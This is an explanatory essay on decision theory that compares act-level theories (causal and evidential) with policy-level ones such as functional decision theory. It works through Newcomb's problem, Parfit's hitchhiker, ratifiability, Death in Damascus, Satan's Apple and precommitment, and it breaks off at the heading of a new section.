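# Policy-level decision theories and the loss of last-moment revision

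## Newcomb's problem, policies and the chance to revise

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose, given what she believes and wants. Most decision theories are act-level theories, which evaluate each act at the time of acting, given what the agent then knows. Under the less common policy-level theories, the agent should look for the best policy (a rule that assigns an act to every observation she might make) or the best output of her decision algorithm, and each of her acts should follow from it.

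For most everyday choices, it makes little difference whether an act-level or a policy-level theory is right. It matters when a predictor forecasts the agent's choice and sets the payoffs accordingly. Agents tend to receive better offers if the predictor expects them to go through with an act that will be to their disadvantage. When the time for that act comes, the agent already has the benefit, and another act looks better. Last-moment revision means replacing the earlier decision at that point, just before acting. The agent should revise under an act-level theory but should usually go through with the act under a policy-level theory, and philosophers disagree about which is rational.

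### The two boxes

The physicist William Newcomb devised the puzzle that gave rise to the dispute, and Nozick (1969) introduced it to philosophers in *Newcomb’s Problem and Two Principles of Choice*. An agent faces a clear box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or both ("two-boxing"). A predictor who is right 99% of the time has already forecast her choice. He put the million in the opaque box if he expected her to take only that box, and left it empty if he expected her to take both. He has since gone away, and the agent knows all of this.

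| | Predictor expected one-boxing | Predictor expected two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Two-boxing pays $1,000 more than one-boxing in either column, so decision theorists say that it dominates one-boxing. But nearly everyone who takes one box is in the left-hand column, and nearly everyone who takes both is in the right-hand one. An agent who uses those odds to average the payoffs across the columns will want to take one box.

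### Two readings of "if"

An act's expected utility is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. The difficulty is choosing the right probabilities. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* describes a student who reasons that, whether or not she is going to pass her exam, she will have more fun if she doesn't study, and who concludes that she shouldn't study. Her mistake is to treat passing as if it had nothing to do with studying. Suppose her chance of passing is 90% if she studies and 20% if she doesn't. Suppose passing has a utility of 1 if she studies and 5 if she doesn't, and failing has a utility of −8 if she studies and −2 if she doesn't. Then studying has an expected utility of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−8) = 0.1, and not studying has 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × (−2) = −0.6, so she should study.

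So the weight on each state of the world has to be the probability of that state *if* the agent performs the act. There are two main views about what this "if" means.

Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the view that one should choose the act that would be the best news to learn one had chosen. It uses ordinary conditional probability. With S₁, S₂ and so on for the possible states, and U for utility:

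EU(A) = Σᵢ P(Sᵢ | A) × U(A & Sᵢ)

If the agent has already observed something, she conditions on that observation as well as on the act.

Causal decision theory (CDT) is the view that one should choose the act with the best expected causal consequences. It replaces the conditional probability with the probability of a counterfactual:

EU(A) = Σᵢ P(A □→ Sᵢ) × U(A & Sᵢ)

Here "A □→ Sᵢ" means that Sᵢ would obtain if the agent were to do A. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, Robert Stalnaker proposed this formula in a 1972 letter to David Lewis, and Allan Gibbard and William Harper developed it in print in 1978. Lewis preferred a formula without counterfactuals. He divided the possibilities into "dependency hypotheses", each a full account of how the things the agent cares about do and do not depend causally on her present acts, and weighted each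 by its unconditional probability: EU(A) = Σᵢ P(Kᵢ) × U(Kᵢ & A). In Newcomb's problem, the two causal formulas lead to the same choice.

Take dollars as the measure of utility. For an EDT agent, the probability of a full box is 0.99 given that she takes one box and 0.01 given that she takes both:

- One box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000
- Both boxes: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

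A CDT agent takes both boxes. She starts with some probability q that the opaque box is already full. Since nothing she does now can change its contents, q is the same whichever act she considers. One-boxing is worth q × $1,000,000, and two-boxing is worth q × $1,000,000 + $1,000. Two-boxing is worth $1,000 more for every value of q, so she doesn't need to know q to choose.

The two theories agree in the student's case because studying is linked to passing only by helping to cause it. They disagree when an act correlates with a state of the world that it does not cause. A clear example is a prediction made yesterday about what someone will do today.

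*Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* includes a good argument for the causal side. Suppose the agent has a friend who has looked inside the opaque box and wants her to get as much money as possible. The friend will advise her to take both boxes whether the opaque box is empty or full. The agent knows this in advance, so she might as well take both without asking, and the same reasoning holds if she has no such friend. The obvious objection is that nearly everyone who takes both boxes goes home with $1,000. Causal decision theorists answer that those people never had a million on offer. What the difference in winnings proves is itself disputed, and after more than fifty years there is still no consensus on the problem.

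### Average takings

Both sides accept that, across many agents whose choices the predictor forecasts with 99% accuracy, one-boxers average $990,000 and two-boxers $11,000. These are the same as the EDT figures, but here they are the average winnings of two groups of people, so a CDT agent has no reason to dispute them.

One-boxers average more than two-boxers even when the predictor is only slightly better than chance. Suppose it predicts both groups with accuracy p. One-boxers then average 1,000,000p dollars, and two-boxers average 1,001,000(1 − p) + 1,000p, which simplifies to 1,001,000 − 1,000,000p. The two averages are equal when 2,000,000p = 1,001,000, or p = 0.5005, and one-boxers average more at any higher accuracy.

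| Accuracy | One-boxers' average | Two-boxers' average |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | $500,000 | $501,000 |
| 50.05% | $500,500 | $500,500 |
| 95% | $950,000 | $51,000 |
| 99% | $990,000 | $11,000 |

With these stakes, one-boxers end up richer on average if the predictor beats a coin toss by more than a twentieth of a percentage point. *An Opinionated Introduction to Newcombology* gives the same calculation for a prisoner's dilemma between two people who think alike, with payoffs of the same size, where each person's choice serves as a forecast of the other's. The essay concludes that Newcomb-like situations are common, since people predict one another with slight accuracy all the time. That follows only if the correlation survives once the agent accounts for everything else she knows about herself and the other person, and if the stakes are as lopsided as a million to a thousand. If the two prizes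 were closer in size, the break-even accuracy would be much higher.

### Seeing the money first

EDT and the policy-level theories both favour one-boxing in the original problem, so we need a harder case to separate them. In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) discuss a variant due to Gary Drescher in which both boxes are clear. (Their paper introduces functional decision theory (FDT), the view that one should choose as if setting the output of one's decision function wherever anyone computes or models that function.) The predictor has put $1,000,000 in the large box if and only if he expected the agent to leave the $1,000 behind on seeing both boxes full. The agent sees that the million is there, and she can take both boxes for $1,001,000 or only the large box for $1,000,000.

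A CDT agent takes both boxes, as before. So does an EDT agent, because she has already conditioned on seeing that the box is full, and her act gives her no further evidence about its contents. Only theories that take into account branches other than the one the agent is in still recommend taking only one box, where a branch is one of the courses of events that a policy covers.

Many people find it absurd to leave $1,000 in plain view, but fewer find it absurd to pay in Parfit's hitchhiker, a problem named after the philosopher Derek Parfit. An agent is dying in the desert, and death would cost her the equivalent of $1,000,000. A driver offers to take her to the city if she will withdraw $1,000 from a cash machine on arrival and hand it over. The driver cannot enforce the deal, but she can detect lies with 99% accuracy. Once the agent is in the city, paying loses her $1,000 and gains her nothing,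 so CDT and EDT agents both refuse. If they know this about themselves, they cannot sincerely promise to pay, and the driver notices and leaves without them.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the two problems are equivalent, and a little bookkeeping bears them out. Count the hitchhiker's outcomes as −$1,000 (rescued and pays), $0 (rescued and refuses) and −$1,000,000 (still in the desert). Adding the same amount to every outcome makes no difference to any choice, so add $1,001,000:

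| Clear boxes | Hitchhiker | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Large box full, agent leaves the $1,000 | Rescued, pays | $1,000,000 |
| Large box full, agent takes both | Rescued, refuses | $1,001,000 |
| Large box empty, agent takes the $1,000 | Still in the desert | $1,000 |

The cases still differ slightly, because an agent facing an empty box has a choice left to make and a hitchhiker left in the desert does not. Yudkowsky and Soares suspect that the cases feel so different because of their framing. The money in the box is vivid in one story, death is vivid in the other, and the hitchhiker who refuses to pay also betrays someone who saved her life. If she minds betraying her rescuer, refusing has a downside that the figures leave out, and paying may be the right choice under an act-level theory too. Newcomb's problem is the cleaner test because it involves no such betrayal.

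### Acts, plans, policies and algorithms

Four terms have distinct meanings from here on. An *act* is a single thing that the agent does at a particular time, such as leaving the $1,000. A *plan* is a course of action that she adopts at a particular moment, in advance of choices she expects to face, and she may later abandon it.

A *policy* does not require such a moment. An agent who has never heard of Newcomb's problem still has a policy for it, in the sense that there are facts about what she would do if she saw a full box and what she would do if she saw an empty one. An *algorithm* is the procedure that turns her beliefs, goals and observations into acts. Very different algorithms can produce the same policy. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that Newcomb's predictor fills the box according to the decision he expects, regardless of how the agent reaches it.

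In the original problem the agent sees nothing relevant before choosing, so a list of her policies is just a list of her acts. With clear boxes she might see either of two things and respond to each in either of two ways, which makes four policies. If the predictor's forecast of her response to a full box is wrong 1% of the time, they yield these averages:

| On seeing a full box | On seeing an empty box | Average |
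|---|---|---|
| Leave the $1,000 | Take the $1,000 | $990,010 |
| Leave the $1,000 | Leave the $1,000 | $990,000 |
| Take both | Take the $1,000 | $11,000 |
| Take both | Leave the $1,000 | $10,010 |

An agent who is looking at a full box and asks only which act is better now correctly finds that taking the $1,000 gains her exactly $1,000. If she compares the first row with the third, she also correctly finds that a policy of taking it costs her $979,010 on average.

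Small changes to the predictor's rule can change which policy is best. *An Opinionated Introduction to Newcombology* describes a version in which the predictor fills the large box only for someone who would leave the $1,000 *whatever* she saw. The policy in the second row is then best, but on the rare occasions when the predictor errs, an agent who follows it leaves the $1,000 beside an empty box and gets nothing.

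### Planning for one's later self

Choices made over time can go wrong even without a predictor. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) defines a dynamic choice problem as one in which each choice in a series seems well suited to the agent's concerns, but the series serves those concerns badly. This often happens because the agent's preferences shift. For example, someone sincerely wants to save for retirement, but each time she could save, she prefers one more small indulgence. The hitchhiker's preferences don't shift. She values her life and her money the same way in the city as she did in the desert, and the only change is that she no longer needs the driver.

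The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* uses Homer's Ulysses to illustrate the approaches an agent might take. Ulysses wants to hear the sirens and then sail home, but their song will make him want to stay. *Naive choice* means assuming that every path is open and setting out on the best one, so a naive Ulysses sails unrestrained and never gets home. *Sophisticated choice* means predicting one's own later choices and adopting only plans one will then want to carry out. A sophisticated Ulysses foresees that he would stay, and has the crew tie him to the mast. *Resolute choice* means carrying out a plan because one adopted it, though a fresh evaluation would favour another act. (Ulysses is a poor model for this last approach, because the song alters what he wants. Its defenders have in mind agents whose basic aims stay put.)

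A naive hitchhiker promises in good faith to pay and then keeps her money. A driver who could detect only insincerity would believe her, so Yudkowsky and Soares assume an agent clever enough to know what she will do on arrival. A sophisticated hitchhiker foresees that she would not pay and looks for a way to commit herself to paying. A resolute hitchhiker promises to pay and does so when she arrives.

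*Dynamic consistency* is agreement between the plan that is rational to choose in advance and the acts that are rational when the time comes to carry it out. CDT and EDT both lack it in this case. Followers of either theory, while still in the desert, would welcome a device that forced them to pay in the city, but without the device they would refuse to pay once they got there.

### Three ways of being unable to revise

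A critic who complains that a policy-level agent "cannot change her mind" might mean any of three things, and they call for different answers.

She might mean that something has physically removed the alternatives. Ulysses tied to the mast is in this position, and so is a Newcomb agent who has had the clear box welded to the floor. *Binding*, or precommitment, is any earlier step that removes or penalises later alternatives. Binding is compatible with act-level theories. Yudkowsky and Soares note that a CDT agent would gladly bind herself to one-boxing before the predictor makes his forecast, since the binding would then help to *cause* the million to be there. Once she has bound herself, she has no further choice about the boxes and so cannot choose badly. The drawbacks are practical, because she has to see the problem coming and have the means to bind herself in time.

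The critic might instead mean that the agent could revise her plan but keeps to it. The hitchhiker is at the cash machine, nobody is guarding her, and she pays anyway. This is resolute choice, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on decision theory gives a reason to doubt that it makes sense: choosing against one's own all-things-considered preference "would seem to defy the very notion of preference". If the hitchhiker cares about keeping her word, that belongs in the description of the outcomes, and paying is then what she prefers. If she is not really free at the cash machine, her case is one of binding after all. A defender of resolute choice has to show that an agent can be free to refuse, stand to gain by refusing, and still have sufficient reason to pay.

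Or the critic might mean that any change of mind is itself an output of the algorithm that the predictor modelled. A common objection is that an FDT agent who is almost certain she is a one-boxer, and therefore about 99% sure that the million is in the box, will decide on reflection to take both. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that this reflection is part of what the predictor was forecasting. They compare the agent and the predictor's model of her to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe, both adding 6288 and 1048. If both work properly, both show 7336, and it makes no sense to imagine one showing a different sum while the other stays the same. Likewise, if the agent's reasoning ends in taking both boxes, a good predictor will have foreseen this and left the million out.

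An agent in this position is as free as anyone else in the ordinary sense. Nothing restrains her, she needs no special willpower, and she can change her mind as often as she likes. But she can't expect her final choice to differ from the prediction more than about 1% of the time. This limit depends on what the predictor has modelled. If he based his forecast only on what she intended at breakfast, he may miss a change of mind at noon, and the comparison with calculators fails.

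### What the last $1,000 costs

Suppose the agent has decided to take only the opaque box but reconsiders at the last moment. If she takes the clear box too, she is certain to gain $1,000, whether the opaque box is full or empty. In this problem, that is the most she can gain from a last-moment change of mind.

Any loss arises earlier, when the predictor judges what she will do. Let f be the probability that he fills the opaque box for an agent of her kind. For a steady one-boxer f is 0.99, and she averages $990,000. An agent who always switches to two boxes at the end averages f × $1,000,000 + $1,000. She does better than the steady one-boxer only if f is above 0.989, so the habit of revising must lower her chance of a full box by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

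If the predictor sees only her first intention, f stays at 0.99 and she averages $991,000, which is $1,000 more than steady one-boxing. If he forecasts her final act with his usual accuracy, f falls to 0.01 and she averages $11,000, so her predictable tendency to take the last $1,000 costs her $979,000 compared with steady one-boxing.

Causal decision theorists can grant all of this and still recommend taking both boxes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on causal decision theory, they may hold that a rational person would cultivate a disposition to one-box before the predictor studies her, but that one-boxing is still irrational when she comes to choose. On this view, an agent who takes both boxes and finds the opaque one empty chose rationally, and her mistake was failing to cultivate that disposition earlier.

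## Deciding afresh at each moment

An agent who follows an act-level theory treats an earlier plan as a reason to act only if the plan has changed her options or aims. The strongest argument for deciding afresh comes from causal decision theorists, who base it on dominance.

### The dominance argument

The predictor has already filled the opaque box or left it empty, and taking both boxes brings $1,000 more in either case. The agent can't change which case she is in, so she should take both.

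The dominance argument depends on the agent being unable to change the state she is reasoning about. In *Why Take Both Boxes?*, Spencer and Wells describe an extortionist who approaches a moviegoer in a car park. She has good reason to believe that he will leave her windshield alone if she pays him $10 and smash it if she doesn't. Whether the windshield ends up broken or whole, she is $10 better off not having paid, so not paying dominates paying. But she should obviously pay, since a new windshield costs $1,000. The dominance reasoning fails here because her payment affects whether the windshield gets broken.

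The argument for two-boxing therefore needs a narrower principle. One act *causally dominates* another if it does better in every state of the world and the agent knows she has no causal influence over which state obtains. The first premise is that choosing an act is irrational if another act causally dominates it. The second is that two-boxing causally dominates one-boxing, because the predictor has already finished his work. Neither premise mentions expected utility, so a two-boxer can offer the argument to someone who doesn't already accept CDT.

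The predictor's accuracy makes no difference to this argument. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on causal decision theory, Howard Sobel held that it works even if the predictor is infallible. With such a predictor, an agent who takes one box is certain to get the million, but she would still have got $1,000 more by taking both.

Past plans make no difference either. Suppose the agent resolved last week to take only the opaque box, and the predictor noticed and put the million in it because of this. Keeping her resolution now costs her $1,000, and breaking it will not empty the box. Burgess (2012), in *Newcomb's problem and its conditional evidence*, concludes more generally that someone can have a reason to intend an act without having a reason to do it.

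Spencer and Wells are two-boxers, but they think the first premise is false. They begin with a case against CDT. A predictor called the Frustrater has divided $100 between boxes A and B, and there is also an envelope containing $40. The agent may take one of the three. If the Frustrater expected her to take one box, he put the $100 in the other. If he expected her to take the envelope, he put $50 in each box. Whatever she believes about the boxes, their expected contents add up to $100, so at least one has an expected value of $50 or more. A CDT agent therefore never takes the envelope, and she nearly always gets nothing. Spencer and Wells hold that she should take the $40, and they turn the case into a counterexample to the dominance principle. They then defend two-boxing through a different principle, which ties rational choice to guidance and to the value an act would actually have. This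 approach seems more secure in Newcomb's problem, because the agent there knows which act would leave her richer, whereas an agent facing the Frustrater usually does not.

### Binding before the prediction and after it

A CDT agent who decides afresh each time can still plan by sophisticated choice, which means starting from the last decision and working backwards. She knows that she will take both boxes when she reaches them. Before then, she treats this as a fact about the future and asks what she can do about it.

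If the predictor has not yet made his prediction, she can bind herself to take only the opaque box. Provided he accounts for this with his usual accuracy, binding herself raises her average payoff from $11,000 to $990,000, so she should be willing to pay up to $979,000 to do it.

Once he has made his prediction, the same binding can't affect what is in the box, and it would make her leave $1,000 behind. She should refuse it even if it is free, and if she has already bound herself, she should be willing to pay up to $1,000 to get out.

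Sometimes an agent never gets the chance to bind herself before the prediction is made. Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, imagines a predictor who makes his forecast before the agent is born. A CDT agent cannot influence this forecast, so she takes both boxes no matter how many ways she has of binding herself.

Meacham also separates two things that "being able to bind oneself" might mean. One is having extra acts available, each of which leads directly to the outcome of some course of action. The other is having the willpower to carry out whatever one has planned. Willpower would not help a CDT agent, because if she carried out a plan whose final step CDT forbids, she would no longer be following CDT. To bind herself, she needs something external, such as a contract, a lock or a machine.

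### Clear boxes and the cash machine

EDT agents take one box in the original Newcomb problem, so they don't need to bind themselves in that case, but they do when the boxes are transparent.

An EDT agent who has seen what the large box holds takes both boxes, just as a CDT agent does. The two theories disagree about whether a correlation without causation should count in a decision. But once she has seen the contents, the probability that the box is full is 1 or 0 whichever act she considers, so a correlation can no longer affect her choice. A good predictor foresees this and usually leaves the large box empty.

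The hitchhiker at the cash machine is in the same position. She is certain to be in the city whether or not she pays, so under both theories she should keep her $1,000.

She can foresee the problem while she is still in the desert. Given the driver's 99% accuracy, an agent who will refuse to pay averages 0.99 × (−$1,000,000) + 0.01 × $0 = −$990,000. If she could commit herself to paying, and the driver judged this with the same accuracy, she would average 0.99 × (−$1,000) + 0.01 × (−$1,000,000) = −$10,990. A device that forces her to pay is therefore worth up to $979,010 to a follower of either theory.

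CDT and EDT differ on how late an agent can still benefit from binding herself. Suppose the predictor has already filled the clear boxes or left them empty, but the agent hasn't looked yet. As Meacham notes, an EDT agent will still bind herself to taking only the large box, because doing so is good evidence that the box is full. A CDT agent will see no benefit in binding herself, because it can no longer affect what the box contains.

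| Chance to bind oneself to leaving the $1,000 | CDT agent | EDT agent |
|---|---|---|
| Before the prediction | Accepts | Accepts |
| After the prediction, before looking | Refuses | Accepts |
| After looking | Refuses | Refuses |

### Would she want to change her decision?

Richard Jeffrey, who developed EDT, came to think that it gave bad advice in problems like Newcomb's. He proposed adding a test, which Sobel sets out and criticises in *Metatickles and Ratificationism* (1986). The agent supposes that she has made her final decision but has not yet acted. She then asks whether, given that decision, some other act would be better. If none would, the decision is *ratifiable*. Jeffrey's slogan was "Choose for the person you expect to be when you have chosen."

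Let a* be the decision to do a. Then a is ratifiable if, for every alternative b, the expected utility of a given a* is at least as great as the expected utility of b given a*. This comparison makes sense only if the agent can imagine deciding on one act and doing another. Jeffrey had in mind accidents such as a stroke. A change of mind would not count, because a* is her final decision.

Suppose the Newcomb agent has decided to take only the opaque box and is now 99% confident that it is full. If a slip of the hand would tell her nothing more about the forecast, she stays 99% confident when she imagines taking both boxes. Carrying out her decision is worth $990,000 and taking both is worth $991,000, so one-boxing fails the test. If she has instead decided to take both, she is only 1% confident that the opaque box is full. Taking both is then worth $11,000 and taking one is worth $10,000,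 so two-boxing passes. Under this test, a temptation to revise at the last moment is a reason against the original decision.

Jeffrey hoped that this would let him reach the causal theorists' answers without bringing causation into the theory. Bas van Fraassen found a case that changed Jeffrey's mind. Two prisoners who think alike must each confess or stay silent. They get four years each if both confess and one year each if both stay silent. If only one confesses, he goes free and the other gets ten years. Suppose that whatever might stop one prisoner from carrying out his decision would probably affect the other in the same way. A prisoner who has decided to confess will then think that if he stayed silent after all, the other would too, and he would get one year instead of four. Confessing therefore fails the test and silence passes, though Jeffrey was sure that confessing was the right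 choice.

Sobel finds this story contrived, since strokes and the like do not usually hit both prisoners at once, so he offers another. A woman at the cinema wants popcorn but is nearly sure that it has sold out. She also believes that a subliminal signal flashes on the screen if and only if there is popcorn, and that she will go to the lobby only if the signal influences her. Suppose she decides to stay in her seat. If she then found herself going anyway, that would be a sign that the signal was flashing and so that there was popcorn. Going therefore looks better than staying, and the decision to stay fails the test. Yet staying is plainly sensible, because she is nearly sure that there is none.

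This is a good objection to Jeffrey's version, but not to William Harper's causal version. Given a decision to stay, the woman thinks there is almost certainly no popcorn, and going to the lobby would not put any there, so staying passes Harper's test.

Other evidentialists hoped that EDT would recommend two-boxing without any added test. In *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, Huttegger (2023) traces this idea to Jeffrey and Ellery Eells. The idea is that whatever makes an agent predictable must work through her beliefs and desires. Once she knows what these are, her act gives her no further evidence about the box, and EDT agrees with CDT. Brian Skyrms modelled this kind of deliberation and found that it can end with the agent undecided between two acts that look equally good. Huttegger changes one of Skyrms's assumptions and gets two-boxing in more cases. EDT and CDT still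 conflict when the agent doubts that she will carry out her decision.

### Death in Damascus

In some problems, every simple choice fails the test. The best known comes from a story by Allan Gibbard and William Harper, which Armendt (2019) quotes in *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability*. A man meets Death in Damascus, and Death tells him, "I am coming for you tomorrow". The man flees to Aleppo, where Death finds him the next day. Death had been surprised to see him in Damascus because Death's appointment book already listed the man for Aleppo.

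*Cheating Death in Damascus* (Soares and Levinstein, 2017) gives a version of this with dollar values. The agent values her life at $1,000, and fleeing to Aleppo costs $1. Death, who is never wrong, predicted yesterday where she would be, and he can't change his plans.

| | Death will be in Damascus | Death will be in Aleppo |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in Damascus | $0 | $1,000 |
| Flee to Aleppo | $999 | −$1 |

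If she decides to stay, she becomes certain that Death will be in Damascus, and fleeing looks better by $999. If she decides to flee, she becomes certain that he will be in Aleppo, and staying looks better by $1,001. A CDT agent will want to revise either decision as soon as she has made it.

One response is to let her deliberate until her beliefs settle. Let p be her confidence that she will stay. Since Death is never wrong, p is also her confidence that he will be in Damascus. Staying is worth $1,000 × (1 − p) and fleeing is worth $1,000 × p − $1. If she starts 90% confident she will stay, staying is worth $100 and fleeing $899. That gives her reason to think she will flee, which lowers p and makes fleeing look less attractive. She stops when the two options are worth the same, at p = 0.5005.

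Among causal decision theorists, James Joyce holds that she may do either at this point, while Frank Arntzenius thinks that CDT settles only what she should believe. Soares and Levinstein point out that she dies either way. An EDT agent dies too, but she stays in Damascus and saves the dollar.

Harper's solution is to let the agent toss a coin to decide whether to stay or flee. Decision theorists call this a *mixed act*, and they call staying and fleeing *pure acts*. If fleeing has no drawback of its own and Death can't predict the coin, a fair toss gives her a 50% chance of survival whichever city he is in, so the decision to toss it is ratifiable. But this option is available only if there is something Death can't predict, and the original story includes no such limit.

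Gibbard and Harper did not regard the instability as a defect in CDT, writing that "the strangeness lies in the cases". Armendt defends this view using an example that Andy Egan devised as an objection to CDT. Mary is wondering whether to shoot her rival. Hitting him is worth 10 to her, missing is worth −10, and not shooting is worth 0. She thinks she probably won't shoot, but that she would hit him if she did. She also knows that most people who shoot have a brain lesion that spoils their aim. On her initial beliefs, CDT favours shooting, which Egan considers plainly irrational. Armendt answers that as Mary becomes inclined to shoot, she gains evidence that she has the lesion, and on her new beliefs CDT favours not shooting. CDT's earlier advice no longer applies once her beliefs change, so it is a mistake to hold her to it.

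That is a fair defence when deliberation takes no time or effort and is over before she acts. In Reed Richter's version of the Damascus story, which Meacham retells, neither condition holds. The man is tired and thirsty in the desert, halfway between the cities and an hour's walk from each. Night will fall in five hours, and if he is still in the desert jackals will eat him, which is worse than meeting Death in a city. He sets out for one city, grows more confident that Death is there, and turns back towards the other. If he follows CDT, he wastes four hours this way, as he could have foreseen at the outset, and then hurries to whichever city is nearer.

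### Weirich's case against the test

If no pure act is ratifiable and no coin is available, an agent who insists on a ratifiable act has nothing to choose. Weirich (1986), in *Decisions in Dynamic Settings*, argues that she can still choose rationally. In his version of Death in Damascus, one act has a better outcome than the other when each is correctly predicted. He says that act is the rational choice, even though the agent will wish she had done the other. The other act is also unratifiable, so its apparent advantage is no objection. In the dollar version, this means staying put and saving the $1.

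Being ratifiable is not enough to make an act rational either. In a problem that Skyrms called the Nice Demon, act A yields 1 and act B yields 2 if the predictor foresees them, and either yields 0 if he doesn't. Both acts are ratifiable, but B is clearly better. Harper's rule is to pick the ratifiable act with the highest expected utility at the last moment of deliberation. If the agent thinks at that moment that the predictor expects A, she will choose A and get 1. Weirich objects that these last-moment expected utilities are out of date by the time she decides, because they don't reflect the information that her own decision provides.

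His most striking example is another of Skyrms's problems, the Shell Game, where the only ratifiable pure act is the worst one:

| | Predictor expects A | Predictor expects B | Predictor expects C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose A | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Choose B | 0 | 10 | 200 |
| Choose C | 0 | 100 | 20 |

The predictor is accurate, so choosing A brings 1, choosing B brings 10 and choosing C brings 20. Yet only A passes the test. An agent who has decided on C would rather do B, which would then bring 200, and one who has decided on B would rather do C. Weirich thinks the agent should choose C.

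He proposes a weaker test, under which a better alternative rules out an act only if no series of further improvements leads from the alternative back to the act. Switching from C to B leads directly back to C, so B doesn't rule out C. The agent then picks the remaining act with the highest payoff if the predictor foresees it. The rule still favours two-boxing in Newcomb's problem, since a one-boxer would want to switch to two-boxing and a two-boxer would never want to switch back.

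The argument depends on intuitions about what to do in these cases, and not everyone shares them. Weirich reports that Eells had the opposite intuition about a problem similar to the Shell Game, and that Harper dismissed cases without mixed acts as pathological. Even so, it is hard to believe that a rational agent must take 1 when she could count on 20. Wanting to revise a decision is at most a reason against it, and it is a weak reason if she would immediately want to revise the replacement too.

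### Satan's Apple

Deciding afresh can also lead to disaster when every separate choice is stable. *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding* (Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne, 2003) illustrates this with a story about Eve. Satan has cut an apple into infinitely many pieces and offers them to her one at a time, faster and faster, so that the offers end after a finite time. Eve likes apple and may take any finite number of pieces without penalty, but if she takes infinitely many, she will have to leave the Garden of Eden.

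In Meacham's version, the pieces are a half, a quarter, an eighth of the apple and so on. Each is worth its size in utility, and expulsion is worth −10. Suppose Eve believes that taking or refusing one piece doesn't affect whether she takes the others. If she will take infinitely many other pieces, refusing the first won't save her. If she will take only finitely many, the first piece won't get her expelled. Either way, she is better off by a half if she takes it. The same reasoning applies to every later piece, so she takes them all and ends up with 1 − 10 = −9. She would have had 0 if she had refused every piece, and almost 1 if she had stopped after a hundred.

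Arntzenius and colleagues separate two versions of the problem. In one, Eve must decide about all the pieces at once. She should not take them all, even though taking each piece dominates refusing it. This dominance reasoning is reliable with finitely many options, since one of them must then be best. Eve has no best option, because she could always add one more piece to any finite number. The only advice available to her is to pick a large finite number.

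They conclude that Eve is rationally required to take every piece if the offers come one at a time and she can't bind herself. A plan to stop after the first million does not help, because when the next piece arrives she will be free to abandon the plan and will have good reason to. To make this easier to accept, they replace Eve with an infinite series of advisors in separate cubicles, each deciding about one piece on her behalf. Advisor 37 can't influence the others, so he should advise her to take piece 37. The others should reason the same way about their own pieces, and their combined advice gets her expelled.

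An EDT advisor might refuse if he thought the others were like him, since his refusal would be evidence of theirs. Arntzenius and colleagues are causal decision theorists and reject this reasoning. They would welcome a way for Eve to bind herself, but it would have to be extremely reliable. As Jamie Dreier pointed out to them, if each later refusal had an independent one-in-ten-million chance of failing, Eve would still be certain to take infinitely many pieces.

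### Is the inability to bind oneself an excuse?

Arntzenius and colleagues conclude that situations like Eve's punish rational people "not for their irrationality, but for their inability to self bind". Meacham states the idea behind this as the *Binding Principle*: if a decision theory gives a counterintuitive result only for agents who can't bind themselves, that result doesn't count against the theory. He reports that the three authors confirmed this as their view.

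The principle would excuse act-level theories in many of the hard cases. Eve could bind herself to stop after a hundred pieces, and the man in the desert could bind himself to keep walking to one city. An EDT agent could bind herself before looking into the clear boxes. A hitchhiker following either act-level theory could bind herself to pay before the driver decided.

The principle doesn't help a CDT agent whose predictor made his forecast before she was born. She would refuse to bind herself and would still end up with $1,000. As Meacham points out, a defender of CDT who adopts the principle can therefore no longer answer complaints about two-boxers' low winnings by pointing to EDT agents' low winnings with clear boxes, because the principle helps those EDT agents but not the CDT agent. The defender would have to fall back on the claim that the predictor rewards irrationality.

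Meacham's main objection is that the principle appeals to a different decision problem from the one at issue. He compares it with defending CDT against Death in Damascus by saying that the trouble arises only for agents who have no mixed acts available. The better prospects of a man with an unpredictable coin do not make CDT's treatment of a man without one any more acceptable. Likewise, the fact that Eve would be fine if she could bind herself does not justify a theory's treatment of her when she can't. Meacham also describes rules that avoid the disaster without binding, including his own "cohesive" theory, under which an agent does what she would have wanted to bind herself to do. A theory that leads to the disaster therefore can't be excused on the grounds that no theory could avoid it without binding.

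The objection succeeds against the principle as he states it, and in one respect being unable to bind oneself is a worse excuse than lacking a coin. A coin that Death can't predict gives the man a chance of survival that neither pure act could give him. But a binding act, as Meacham defines it, leads only to outcomes that some series of ordinary acts would also reach. Eve, for example, can stay in the Garden without a lock or a contract if she stops taking pieces.

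But Arntzenius and colleagues have another argument that does not depend on the Binding Principle. They argue that an agent only ever faces one decision at a time, so there are no standards of rationality for a series of choices beyond those for each choice in it. When the hundred-and-first piece arrives, Eve does better by taking it, whatever she does later. A rule that makes her refuse will keep her in the Garden if she follows it every time, but they would say that it gives her no good reason to refuse this piece. On that view, Meacham's rules avoid the disaster only by requiring an irrational act.

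The dispute therefore returns to whether the dominance argument can justify losses that the agent can foresee. Eve's loss is the easiest to discount because it takes infinitely many choices, and intuitions about infinity are unreliable. That objection doesn't apply to the hitchhiker, who loses through a single choice.

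## Making a plan and keeping to it

The hitchhiker would live if she could sincerely promise to pay. She could do so by binding herself to pay, but she may have no lock or contract in the desert. From the 1980s onwards, several philosophers argued that she needs neither, because adopting a plan can itself make it rational to carry the plan out. They were writing about ordinary plans and promises, and their arguments do not rely on claims about decision algorithms.

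### Saving the cost of a lock

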